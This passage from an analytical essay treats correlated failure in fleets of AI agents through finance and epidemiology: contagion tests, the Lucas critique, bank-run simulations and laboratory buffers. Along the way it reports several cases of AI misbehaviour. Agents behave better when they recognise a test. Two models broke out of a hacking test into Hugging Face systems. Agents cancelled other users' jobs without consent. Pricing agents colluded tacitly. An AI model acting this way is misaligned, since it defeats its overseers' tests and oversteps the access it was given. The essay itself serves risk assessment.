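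*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a public database can reveal without better data. It uses driverless cars as the test case because companies that test them in California must report every collision within ten days and their mileage each year. The paper compares these records with the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on press reports. The database's entries on driverless cars appeared on average 170 days after the event.

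For each of 85 months, Abraham and colleagues applied the same rules to both sources and sorted the month into one of six phases, which ranged from no recorded incidents through rapid expansion to rare and under control. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so they calculated Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

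Kappa is 0 when two sources agree as often as chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree. Correcting for chance matters most when one label is very common. Two people who each call 90% of months "quiet" at random will agree 82% of the time, with a kappa of 0. Here the sources agreed in 13 months (15.3%), and chance alone would produce about 8 matches (9.7%), so kappa was (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097), or 0.062.

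Some disagreement was unavoidable because the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and the mandatory reports never produced a no-incident phase. But in the other 39 months, the phases matched only a third of the time, compared with about a fifth expected by chance. A delay between the two series doesn't explain the mismatch either. Their monthly counts had a correlation of 0.12, and shifting one series by up to six months in either direction never produced a statistically significant match.

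Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can learn more from the same database. By reading the individual reports, they identified three events that they used to explain changes in risk: Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. This is plausible, but they seem to have read the reports themselves after analysing the mandatory records, so it isn't a blind test of expert judgement.

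The monthly number of incidents in the database stayed flat between late 2020 and late 2024, but when divided by miles driven, the rate appeared to fall. With so few incidents, however, the fall could easily have been chance (p = 0.27). Deepfakes have no equivalent of mileage, so the researchers estimated use from the popularity of eight software tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. That popularity indicates how many programmers liked the tools, not how many fakes people made with them.

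Model providers could supply a much better denominator for agents, such as the number of tasks completed or hours worked. Counting incidents would still be of little use for measuring correlated failure if a provider outage that stopped a thousand companies counted the same as one company's wrong invoice. Each entry also needs to record how many agents and firms were affected and which component failed.

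### Shared cause, contagion or chance

*No Contagion, Only Interdependence* (Forbes and Rigobon, 2002) showed that the correlation between two stock markets rises with volatility even when the link between them hasn't changed. Economists used to take a jump in correlation after a crash as evidence of contagion. Similarly, if two agents' error counts start to move together during a bad week, that isn't enough to conclude that errors have begun to pass between them.

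The argument needs only one equation. If x is the daily number of errors by a planning agent and y the number by a coding agent that uses its plans, let

y = a + βx + e

where β is the number of extra coding errors for each extra planning error, and e is everything else that affects the coding agent. When β is positive, the correlation between x and y is

√(β² × Var(x) / (β² × Var(x) + Var(e)))

where Var is the variance. Suppose β is 1 and Var(e) is 3. In a calm week Var(x) is 1, and the correlation is √(1/4), or 0.5. After a faulty update, the planner's errors swing more widely and Var(x) rises to 9. The correlation is now √(9/12), or 0.87, although each planning error still causes exactly one extra coding error.

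To correct for this, Forbes and Rigobon divide the correlation measured in the crisis, r, by √(1 + δ(1 − r²)), where δ is the proportional increase in Var(x). In the example δ is 8, and the formula turns 0.87 back into 0.5. They applied the correction to the American crash of 1987, the Mexican devaluation of 1994 and the Asian crisis of 1997. Unadjusted correlations gave evidence of contagion in several countries each time, but almost all of that evidence disappeared after the adjustment.

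In a 1993 study cited by Forbes and Rigobon, Lee and Kim found that the average weekly correlation between twelve stock markets rose from 0.23 before the 1987 crash to 0.39 afterwards. By the formula, a rise of about 80% in the volatility of the market where the trouble started would be enough to explain this increase without any change in the links between the markets.

Forbes and Rigobon use "contagion" only for links that become stronger in a crisis. They call a steady link "interdependence", though it can still carry a great deal of damage from one market to another. In the terms used here for agents, the coding agent's extra errors are contagion in both weeks. The correction assumes that trouble starts in one market and that no outside shock hits both at once. A faulty update that affects both agents directly would violate the second assumption.

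An assessor should therefore compare β, rather than the correlation, before and during an incident. But β is hard to estimate if both agents also respond to something else, or if each affects the other. Economists need an event that hits only one market, such as purely local news, and Forbes and Rigobon consider such events rare. With AI agents, the operator can create the event by planting an error in the planner on randomly chosen days and leaving the coding agent alone. The operator can then measure how many extra errors the coding agent makes as a result.

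To tell a shared fault from contagion after a real incident, the assessor has to rely on timing and on which agents were unaffected. A fault in a shared component tends to hit its users at about the same time, even those that have never exchanged a message, and not to affect other agents. Contagion spreads along the links between agents, with a delay at each step. But if a supplier releases a faulty update to one group of customers after another, the failures will occur in sequence and look like contagion.

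### The outages of November 2026

A recent cluster of technology failures shows how hard the distinction can be to draw. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes seven failures within a week. Microsoft's email and workplace tools went down on 11 November. On 13 November, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase had problems on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) did the next day.

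The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures, and most of the causes they gave were specific to one organisation. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. JPMorgan's bug also delayed payments from people sending money to its customers, so a cause specific to one organisation can still have effects outside it.

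The lack of a single culprit doesn't quite show that the failures coincided by chance. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations were hurrying to repair them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the NSA's outage on systems that did not restart properly after such repairs, although the agency itself spoke of routine maintenance. Rushed repairs could raise the failure rate of many organisations in the same month without any of them affecting another. That would be a common exposure, but only the NSA's outage has been publicly linked to the repairs, and Microsoft's defect predated the PHP warning in October.

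Whether chance is a good explanation depends on how common such outages are. If they happen independently at an average rate of one a week, a week with seven or more would occur about once in 230 years. At an average of two a week, it would occur about once in four years. There is no agreed count of outages, and press attention makes one harder to obtain. Marriott's sign-in problem might not have made national news in an ordinary week, but it did after the flight stoppage. If the cluster includes problems that small, the base rate should include them too, which makes coincidence more plausible.

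Maintenance records could provide better evidence. If hurried repairs were responsible, organisations that repaired PHP quickly should have had more outages in the following weeks than similar organisations that didn't use it. If there was no difference, the repair explanation would be much less plausible.

### What to look for in a finished model

Readers of an AI risk model should be able to tell which numbers were measured on the agents in question, which come from other agents or fields, and which are only illustrative. Nagaraj and Lee say that their numbers are illustrative, and describe fitting the model to data from deployed agents and markets as the central open problem.

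Replacing each single value with a range shows which conclusions hold despite such uncertainty. In the example, the expected loss per agent in the worst 5% of periods falls from 0.75 to 0.35 if shared shocks strike in 1% of periods instead of 3%, and rises to 1.15 if they strike in 5%. In all three cases, adding agents doesn't remove the effect of the shock, so that conclusion doesn't depend on the invented 3%. However, the reserve a company needs varies more than threefold across the three cases.

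The model should also do better than a simpler one. Suppose an epidemic model fits a fleet's failure log well, but a model with one shared fault and no links fits it equally well. The company then has no reason, based on the log, to believe that errors are spreading or to pay for checks that would stop the spread. Nine of the COVID-19 models would have failed an even easier test, because they predicted no better than a forecast that repeated last week's number.

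Finally, the modeller should write down a prediction that could turn out wrong. Before a company adds a check to every handover, the model might predict that R for planted errors will fall from 1.5 to between 0.6 and 0.9. If R is still 1.4, the model's assumptions about the adoption rate, the contacts or the checks are wrong, and the company should find out which before relying on the model for anything larger. The modeller should also report the predictions that failed. Cramer and colleagues point out that scoring forecasts only at turning points can reward a model that constantly predicts dramatic change, and a model that correctly forecast one AI outage may have forecast twenty others that never happened.

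## Testing whether the results hold when agents adapt

Agents may start relying on a new check. If a check that should halve R from 1.5 to 0.75 also makes agents adopt 50% more errors, R falls only to about 1.1, and errors can still spread. Every adoption rate and correlation in an AI risk model comes from agents working under particular conditions, and a new safeguard changes those conditions.

### Behaviour that changes with the rules

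Economists ran into this problem in the 1970s. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) recount in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* that economists had until then relied on large statistical models. A central part of these models was the Phillips curve, a pattern in which unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. Governments, it seemed, could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But when they tried this, firms and workers changed how they set prices and negotiated wages. Inflation rose and unemployment didn't fall.

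The Lucas critique, which Robert Lucas published in 1976, holds that people's decision rules depend on the policy they face, so a pattern estimated under one policy may not survive another. Charles Goodhart had made a related point in 1974, now known as Goodhart's law, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The banks that shrank their balance sheets just before the reporting date for their systemic scores are an example. Similarly, if a company noticed that agents which write long explanations make fewer errors, and began to reward long explanations, its agents would write longer explanations but would not necessarily make fewer errors.

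Economists responded by modelling what people believe and want, instead of only the patterns in their past behaviour. An assessor of AI agents can do a rough version of this by asking why an agent adopts errors. An agent that adopts them because it can't see the original request will probably keep doing so under a new rule. If it adopts them because it trusts the checker, changing the checker may also change how often it adopts them.

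### Danger created by people's own reactions

Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin (2003) used the term *endogenous risk* for danger that comes from how people in a system react, rather than from an outside shock. A trader who sells to prepare for a fall in prices makes the fall larger, whereas a farmer who prepares for a storm has no effect on the storm.

Portfolio insurance is an example of this. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists it among the causes of the stock market crash of 19 October 1987. Suppose a fund worth 100 must never fall below 80, which leaves a cushion of 20. Its rule is to hold three times the cushion in shares, or 60, and the rest in cash. If share prices fall by 5%, the fund loses 3 and the cushion shrinks to 17. The fund may now hold only 51 in shares but still has 57, so it sells 6, about a tenth of its shares.

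One fund can do this without affecting the market. But suppose prices fall by 5%, and so many funds follow the rule that selling a tenth of their shares lowers prices by another 2.5%. That fall forces them to sell again, which lowers prices by another 1.25%, and so on, until the total fall is about 10%. If twice as many funds used the rule, each round of selling would cause a fall as large as the one before, and prices would keep dropping until other buyers arrived or the funds ran out of shares. A test on past prices, from a time when few funds used the rule, would not show these further falls.

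Behaviour can also change abruptly. Danielsson suggests that banks aim for profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and for survival on the remaining one. In *AI and financial stability*, Danielsson (2025) adds that nobody can observe how market participants and authorities will react in a crisis until one happens. A model fitted to ordinary days may therefore be very accurate on those days and still predict the wrong behaviour in a crisis.

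### People avoid each other when cases rise

The basic epidemic model keeps contact rates fixed, but people tend to stay at home when a disease spreads. Fenichel and colleagues (2011) modeled this by having people weigh the benefits of meeting others against the risk of infection.

Adaptation can greatly change a forecast. With an R0 of 2 and fixed contacts, an epidemic grows until half the population has caught the disease. If people instead halve their contacts once 1% of the population is infected, R drops to about 1 and cases level off while almost everyone is still susceptible. If cases then fall and people start meeting again, the epidemic resumes. A forecaster who assumed fixed contacts could misread the plateau as a sign that half the population was already immune, and advise lifting restrictions too early.

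Finance and epidemiology both study systems in which people react. AI agents differ from bankers and patients mainly in how they react and in who else reacts to them.

### What is new with AI agents

People change their habits at different speeds, so a population usually shifts gradually. But a model update that makes agents slightly more likely to accept other agents' work changes every department at once, and any adoption rate measured the day before is out of date. A company can update a few agents first and compare them with the rest, although the result may not hold once most of the other agents have changed too.

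Attackers also adapt, and they can search for the weak point. In their work on fleets that share a model, Nagaraj and Lee treat a bad update as a shock whose timing nobody chose, so the frequency of past bad updates helps estimate how likely another one is. Past frequency is less informative for attacks, because an attacker chooses the time, target and method. Danielsson points out that an attacker can wait until markets are under stress, or create the stress first with a false report that a bank is failing.

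For example, if a serious outage happens on one day in 100 and a market crisis on one day in 1,000, and the two are unrelated, they coincide about once in 270 years. An attacker who has an outage ready and waits for a crisis can make them coincide within about three years.

The same problem affects results about the spread of errors. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, R is 2 and an outbreak reaches 80% of an undivided fleet. Splitting the fleet into 16 isolated blocks limits an outbreak that starts in one block to 5% of the fleet. An attacker who can start an outbreak in every block still reaches 80%.

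Agents may also recognise a test. That has happened with machines before: Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while a test was running. Engineers had written that software on purpose, whereas an AI agent might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. If an agent recognises a share q of its tests, the failure rate that testers observe is

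q × failure rate in recognised tests + (1 − q) × failure rate elsewhere

Suppose an agent fails 0.5% of the tests it recognises, but 4% of both real tasks and the tests it doesn't recognise. If it recognises 80% of its tests, testers will measure a failure rate of 1.2%, less than a third of the rate on real tasks. More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the gap. Testers can compare the agent's behaviour on obvious tests and on close copies of real tasks. Different behaviour suggests that the agent recognises tests, but similar behaviour doesn't rule this out, since it may have recognised both.

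Agents can also cheat on a test. Danielsson describes a July 2026 test of hacking ability in which two OpenAI models, looking for the test's answers, broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident shows that testers can't assume an agent will stay inside the test environment. It doesn't show how the models behave in ordinary use, because the testers had switched off the filters that normally block risky hacking.

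### Deference that rises under stress

A company might expect to avoid correlated failure by running every agent on a different model. Nagaraj and Lee show how it could still occur if agents follow each other more closely under stress. In their model, each agent's loss is its own mishaps plus a fraction λ of the average loss of the other agents. The fraction λ measures deference, or how strongly agents follow their peers. If the agents' own mishaps cost μ on average, the average loss per agent in a large fleet settles at

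μ / (1 − λ)

Suppose the agents share no model, prompt or tool, and μ is 0.15. In normal periods λ is 0.1, so the average loss is 0.15/0.9, or 0.167. Under stress λ rises to 0.6 and the average loss more than doubles, to 0.375. If stress occurs in 3% of periods, those periods make up three-fifths of the worst 5%. The average loss in the worst 5% is then 0.6 × 0.375 + 0.4 × 0.167, or 0.292, compared with 0.173 over all periods. Adding agents or models doesn't close this gap, because every agent becomes more deferential at the same time.

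The rise in deference matters more here than its level. If λ were always 0.6, losses would be higher but steady, at 0.375 in every period. Constant deference at that level makes a shared shock 2.5 times worse, but it doesn't cause the shock.

These agents still share the stressful period itself, an exposure that a map of models and tools would not show. Dividing the fleet into 16 groups with independent periods of stress would cut the gap between bad periods and the average from 0.119 to 0.023. But in practice, a market panic or a large outage would probably stress most of the groups at once.

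Nagaraj and Lee call rising deference a conjecture that no experiment has tested. The conjecture is plausible because an agent with little time or poor evidence has more reason to rely on others. They suggest testing it by giving agents shorter deadlines or conflicting information and measuring whether λ increases.

### One warning, two outcomes

Adaptation can make a system safer as well as more dangerous. Suppose each infected agent has four contacts, and each contact adopts the error 40% of the time. R is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, and an outbreak that takes off reaches about 64% of a large population. If the operator adds a warning that makes agents more careful and cuts the adoption rate to 20%, R falls to 0.8. One infection then leads to an average of five infections in total, including the first.

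A busy day could undo this if agents under pressure check less. If the adoption rate doubled from 0.2 to 0.4, R would return to 1.6, and with four contacts a rise to 0.25 is enough to bring R to 1. But agents under pressure might also consult fewer others. If the adoption rate doubled while contacts fell from four to two, R would stay at 0.8. A test on a quiet day can't show whether R will rise or fall under pressure, so the operator has to measure the adoption rate and the number of contacts under the load at which the warning will be needed.

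### Agents that have teammates

Experiments already show that agents behave differently in a team than alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight coders. They tested five Claude models, with about 30 runs for most combinations of model and set-up. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching 95% of cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

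Teams gave up more safety than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract readers while avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap in this task, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Replacing Opus 4.1 with Mythos Preview would therefore have greatly widened the gap in the sepsis task and narrowed it in the news task, and tests of single agents wouldn't have predicted either change.

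Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent does its own part and leaves the overall result to others. Teams were less likely to run the finished program, notice the harm or try to fix it. Controlling for these three behaviours shrank the gap by 84%. The explanation is less certain than that figure suggests, because the AI model that labelled the behaviours knew how each run had ended, although it had to support its labels with quotations. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was to put one coder in charge of safety and have the manager write down what safety required.

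Those agents all worked towards one goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent a different user to serve, in 77 scenarios where the users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group booking or a queue for software changes. When the users shared a computing budget, a single Claude Opus 5 agent serving all of them achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't.

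As teams sharing a computing budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that ever took an action fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. The scenarios also differed between team sizes, so size may not explain all of the drop. Still, contact rates measured in a team of 4 could be badly wrong for a team of 16. When resources were scarce, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

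In the clinic, when the facts about an urgent patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams often failed to book the patient in time even though one agent had all the facts by the end. Having all the information in one place may therefore explain only part of the single agent's advantage. Clearer instructions about booking and follow-through raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% that a single agent achieved without those instructions. The failure rate therefore depends on the agents' instructions, and an estimate of it is valid only for the instructions they were given.

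Correct information can also slow agents down. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 agents chose between server A, which could process six jobs a round, and server B, which could process two. When the agents could see how many requests had succeeded and failed, all 16 chose A first. The ten that A rejected all switched to B, and the eight still waiting all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. Agents that couldn't see these counts mostly retried A and finished sooner.

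In another version, server A had failed and recovered, but the official report still listed it as down. Nine jobs remained, and the two servers together could complete eight. When Claude Haiku 5.5 agents saw a record of one successful request at A, all nine chose A, so only six jobs finished and B stood idle. The information still helped overall, cutting missed deadlines from 30% to 19%, because few agents tried A without it. The organiser of a two-round stress test faces the same crowding problem when it tells every firm where there is spare capacity.

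### Simulated markets and bank runs

The evidence on herding is mixed. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated an experiment in which 32 financial professionals had traded an asset after receiving private hints about its value, this time with four language models as the traders. The models followed their private hints in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. They ignored their hints and traded on other traders' actions in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals.

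The models are now old, and small changes in the instructions affected the result. When Hansen and Lee told the agents how to maximise profit, the agents began to follow others when doing so was profitable, though not readily. When red stood for good news and green for bad, the agents gave very few rational answers, although the underlying probabilities were the same.

In that experiment, other traders' actions were a clue to the asset's value but didn't change it. In a bank run, however, each withdrawal weakens the bank. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated a bank with 15 depositors over 12 rounds. The bank could have survived if they had kept their money in, but it failed in 77% of runs across seven models. In a similar game about renewing loans, the borrower failed in 83% of runs.

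The set-up may have made runs more likely. Each agent stated a probability of withdrawing, and the program then drew the action at random using that probability. Even if all 15 depositors gave a probability of 5% in every round, about seven would leave by the end. The failures therefore don't show that most agents had decided to run. An agent that controls a real account would have to choose whether to withdraw, and might stay.

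Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, also used a language model to play depositors. As they raised the rate at which bad news spilled over from one bank to others, the risk of failure stayed low until the rate reached around 0.10, then jumped. A supervisor who observed agents at a spillover rate of 0.05 could easily conclude that the links between banks didn't matter.

Traders also adapt to the kind of trader they meet. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in a market where six agents predicted the price of an asset over 50 periods. The price in each period was

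(average prediction + 3) / 1.05

If everyone predicts the asset's true value of 60, the price is 60, but if everyone predicts 100, the price is about 98, so a shared wrong prediction turns out to be nearly right. Some advanced models kept the price near 60 when they traded only with copies of themselves, but began to follow trends when they traded with trend-followers. This could raise their profits while making prices less stable. Runs of the same mixed market sometimes stayed calm and sometimes produced repeated bubbles, so one calm run is weak evidence that the next will be calm.

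How agents adapt depends on how they learn. *Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compared two kinds of AI investor that had to decide whether to pull money out of a fund. Agents that learned by trial and error withdrew too often when staying invested occasionally led to a loss, even if staying would have paid better on average. Once they stopped choosing to stay, they got no new experience that could correct the mistake. The other kind, language models, reasoned about average payoffs and avoided this mistake. But when the right choice depended on what the others would do, the language models formed different beliefs and the outcome became hard to predict.

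Giving each language model a slightly different private signal about the fund made their decisions more consistent. But in Ezaki and colleagues' study of servers, described below, different inputs helped spread agents out, so an assessor can't assume that a measure that reduces crowding in one setting will do the same in another.

Agents can also learn to cooperate at everyone else's expense. Anand and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which simple pricing algorithms reliably learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Fish and colleagues found in 2024 that pricing agents built on language models did so too. A regulator that watched only for messages between agents would miss this cooperation.

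### Running the same agents again under a new rule

AI agents are much easier to study than banks in one respect. A company can copy its agents, change one rule and run them again from the same starting point, whereas nobody can rerun the 2008 financial crisis with different capital rules. This directly answers part of the Lucas critique, because the company can observe how its agents react to a new rule instead of assuming that they won't react.

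Fu and colleagues did this with their simulated bank, where the average failure rate fell from 77% to 26% when depositors could form a coalition whose members promised to stay. Ezaki and colleagues kept the record of A's success fixed and varied only whether the agents in a group all received the same unexplained number or different ones. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, agents given different numbers spread their requests across both servers and more jobs finished, although each server's overall share of the choices barely changed. The experiment changed how often agents acted together while keeping their average behaviour almost the same, which is hard to achieve with banks.

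Saxena and colleagues note that Google's service doesn't let users reproduce a run exactly, and that OpenAI's doesn't fully guarantee it. A company can compensate by repeating each condition many times, but small samples leave a lot of doubt. For example, Fu and colleagues ran each combination of model, game and rule five times, and five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%.

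Agents may also react to the description of a rule instead of its effects. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) reports that simulated agents followed the script in their instructions rather than the payoffs the program applied. A rerun under a new penalty might therefore show only how agents respond to reading about a penalty. The experimenter can check for this by changing the payoff and the wording separately.

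A company can copy only its own agents for the rerun, not its customers, its competitors' agents or an attacker who will study the new rule for months. Agents that learn from markets may also change between the rerun and actual use. Meng and Chen describe AI traders that developers retrain on prices the traders' own earlier predictions helped move.

### Which methods still work

Before choosing a method, an assessor needs to know how the agents adapt. Five grades cover most cases.

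| Grade | What changes the agents' behaviour | Methods that remain usable |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing that the assessor has varied | All of them, with rates measured once |
| Rule-following | Conditions such as load or team size, in a repeatable way | Failure counts, clearing models and epidemic models, with rates measured in each condition |
| Learning | Experience, stored memories or model updates | The same models over short periods, with new measurements after every change |
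| Strategic | What an agent, a user or an attacker stands to gain | Dependency maps, reverse stress tests, and exercises in which participants and attackers can respond |
| Test-aware | Whether the agent thinks it is in a test | Dependency maps, records of real work, and limits that hold whatever the agent does |

To find the grade, the assessor reruns one task, changing one condition at a time. The agents might work alone and then in a team, at normal and at triple load, before and after an update, with and without an incentive to break a rule, and in an obvious test and a close copy of real work. If a change affects the results more than chance would explain, the agents belong in the corresponding grade or a higher one. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, especially for test awareness.

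When agents act strategically, past frequencies are no longer a reliable guide to future probabilities, but a dependency map can still show what an attacker could reach. The map needs frequent updates because agents can create new links, as OpenAI's agents did with their message board. If agents can detect tests, passing one is weak evidence of safety, though failing one is still a warning.

The grade also depends on the question, so one fleet can have several grades. The ten payment agents that all run on model B stop in an outage whatever their habits are, so the assessor can treat them as fixed when counting how many would fail. How often they approve a wrong invoice may depend on how busy they are, so the assessor should measure it separately on quiet days and at the end of the month. If an attacker plants false bank details for them to read, the assessor should use the strategic grade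 even if the agents never change, because the attacker can keep trying until one version works.

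## Choosing safeguards for the whole system

A safeguard can reduce one kind of failure while increasing another. If a company sends all its agents' work through a single reviewing agent, fewer errors spread from agent to agent (contagion), but every task now depends on the reviewer (common exposure). An assessor therefore needs to know which of the two causes more damage, and what burden each safeguard adds when nothing is going wrong.

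### Capital buffers

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners. It absorbs losses of any kind, including those from a shared shock such as a recession, before they reach the bank's creditors. But owners usually expect a higher return than lenders do, so more capital can make loans more expensive.

Nagaraj and Lee give three reasons why AI harm has no equivalent of capital. First, harm has no common unit. One session can leak customer records, misdirect a payment and break a rule, and there is no agreed rate for converting one into another. Second, safeguards can't replace one another as dollars can. A company can't use spare hours of human review to undo a deletion. The value of a single safeguard also depends on how much of it is already in place. In their simulation, an extra unit of review cut extreme losses by $4,056 when there was hardly any review and by only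 $589 when there was plenty. Third, some harm is irreversible. A bank can replace lost money later, but no reserve can make leaked records secret again.

The first reason is the weakest, because courts and insurers already put prices on injuries and data leaks, and banks already hold capital against fraud and system failures. These prices are crude, but many of the weights in bank regulation are too. The other two reasons are harder to answer. A company with a large reserve fund still can't pay its suppliers while its payment agents are down, and the fund can compensate the victims of a leak but can't reverse the leak.

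For outages, spare capacity is a closer equivalent to capital than money is. It can be measured, for example in tasks per day, and it can absorb a failure before others are affected. In the earlier example where 30 firms switched providers at once, 14 more units of capacity would have covered the shortfall. In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) asked whether financial firms need something similar for cyberattacks. Her options included completely separate backup systems, the ability to rebuild core systems from scratch, and arrangements for one institution to take over another's basic functions, as in a Ukrainian programme launched in 2022. All of these measures are expensive to keep idle, and none of them helps with a leak.

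### A buffer for frontier laboratories

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes buffers for frontier laboratories, the companies that develop the most advanced models. The proposal covers AI systems that laboratories use for their own research and production, which are often more capable than released systems and subject to fewer rules. Riskier systems would need more testing and tighter limits, much as banks must hold more capital against riskier loans.

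Three measures would determine the requirements. The main one, effective compute-at-risk, estimates how much harm a misbehaving model could do:

compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry. The second measure counts the hours experts have spent attacking the model to find weaknesses, giving more weight to independent testers and those with fuller access. The third scores how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar conditions.

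In Mehta's worked example, a laboratory uses a research agent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Its autonomy is about 0.70 and its reach about 0.15, and multiplying the three numbers gives 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the laboratory has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so the calculation uses the top of each plausible range, 0.85 and 0.25. This gives 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the illustrative threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest tier. That tier requires 1,000 weighted hours of testing and a safety score of 0.75. Testers have spent 1,680 hours on the agent, but these count as only 588 after weighting, and its safety score is 0.62. The laboratory would have to cut the agent off from production code, stop giving it new users or tools, and submit to an independent evaluation.

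This design partly addresses Nagaraj and Lee's second objection, because a low score on either testing or safe behaviour raises the requirements even if the other score is high. The requirements work more like conditions on a licence than like a bank's buffer. They aim to prevent failure, as Nagaraj and Lee recommend, but they give the laboratory nothing to absorb the loss if the agent fails anyway.

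The measures define reach relative to the most widely used model, so doubling every model's reach would leave all the scores unchanged, much as the systemic-bank score misses growth that all banks share. This is a problem because Mehta wants requirements to tighten for the whole sector when total compute-at-risk rises quickly. The proposed trigger also includes test results and benchmark trends, but these track capability rather than reach.

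A laboratory could also meet the testing requirement cheaply. It could make up the 412 missing hours with 412 hours of work by fully independent testers with full access, or with about 1,370 more hours by its own team. Mehta would discount repeated tests of the same weakness, but hours still measure effort rather than what the testers found.

No one has tried the system, and Mehta acknowledges obstacles. AI capability has no balance sheet to audit and no market price that reflects its risk. It also changes within weeks or months, and no lender of last resort can step in after a failure. Ratios and tiers could therefore give false assurance.

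The proposed government clearinghouse may be the most useful part. It would collect reports from every laboratory and raise an alert if the same kind of attack worked on two laboratories' models within a set period. This would address common exposure directly, which no single laboratory can do alone.

### Why the safest choice for one can be worse for all

Diversity among a system's members protects against common exposure because some keep working when others fail. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale and colleagues, 2011) examines why banks may not choose enough diversity. As in Haldane and May's model, spreading investments makes each bank safer but a joint failure more likely.

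In a simple example, two banks can invest in two assets whose losses are independent and follow a bell curve. Each bank fails if it loses more than a fixed amount, set so that a bank with everything in one asset has a 5% chance of failing.

| How the banks invest | Each bank fails | Both fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Each holds a different asset | 5% | 0.25% |
| One splits its money 75/25, the other 25/75 | 1.9% | 0.4% |
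| Both split it 50/50 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

A 50/50 split is safest for each bank but gives the highest chance of a joint failure. If a joint failure does more than about five times the damage of a single one, the 75/25 arrangement is better for society. Complete separation is the best of the three only if a joint failure is nearly 40 times as bad as a single one. Beale and colleagues therefore suggested that regulators encourage banks to diversify in different ways, instead of discouraging diversification.

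Having two models check every invoice is the AI counterpart of a 50/50 split. This is sensible for one company, but if every company uses the same pair, they will all accept any bad invoice that both models miss. Companies could use different pairs and keep most of the benefit. However, no company gains much by choosing an unusual pair, so they are unlikely to do it without an outside incentive.

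### When a more accurate model makes everyone worse off

Sharing a model can also do harm even when nothing has gone wrong. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

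A small example shows how the algorithm can leave both firms worse off. Three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0. Each additional pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a recruiter half as likely to produce that ranking, so the recruiter puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time. The algorithm does so 59.8% of the time.

| What the firms use | Average value of a firm's hire |
|---|---|
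| Both use their own recruiters | 62.1 |
| One firm switches to the algorithm | 63.8 for that firm |
| Both use the algorithm | 61.8 |
| One firm then goes back to its recruiter | 61.4 for that firm |

Each of two firms does better using an algorithm that ranks job candidates, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither used it. When they share a ranking, the second firm to hire takes the next name on the list, so the same errors that may have affected the first firm's choice can affect its own. A separate recruiter assesses the remaining candidates independently and sometimes finds a better one. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow down every driver.

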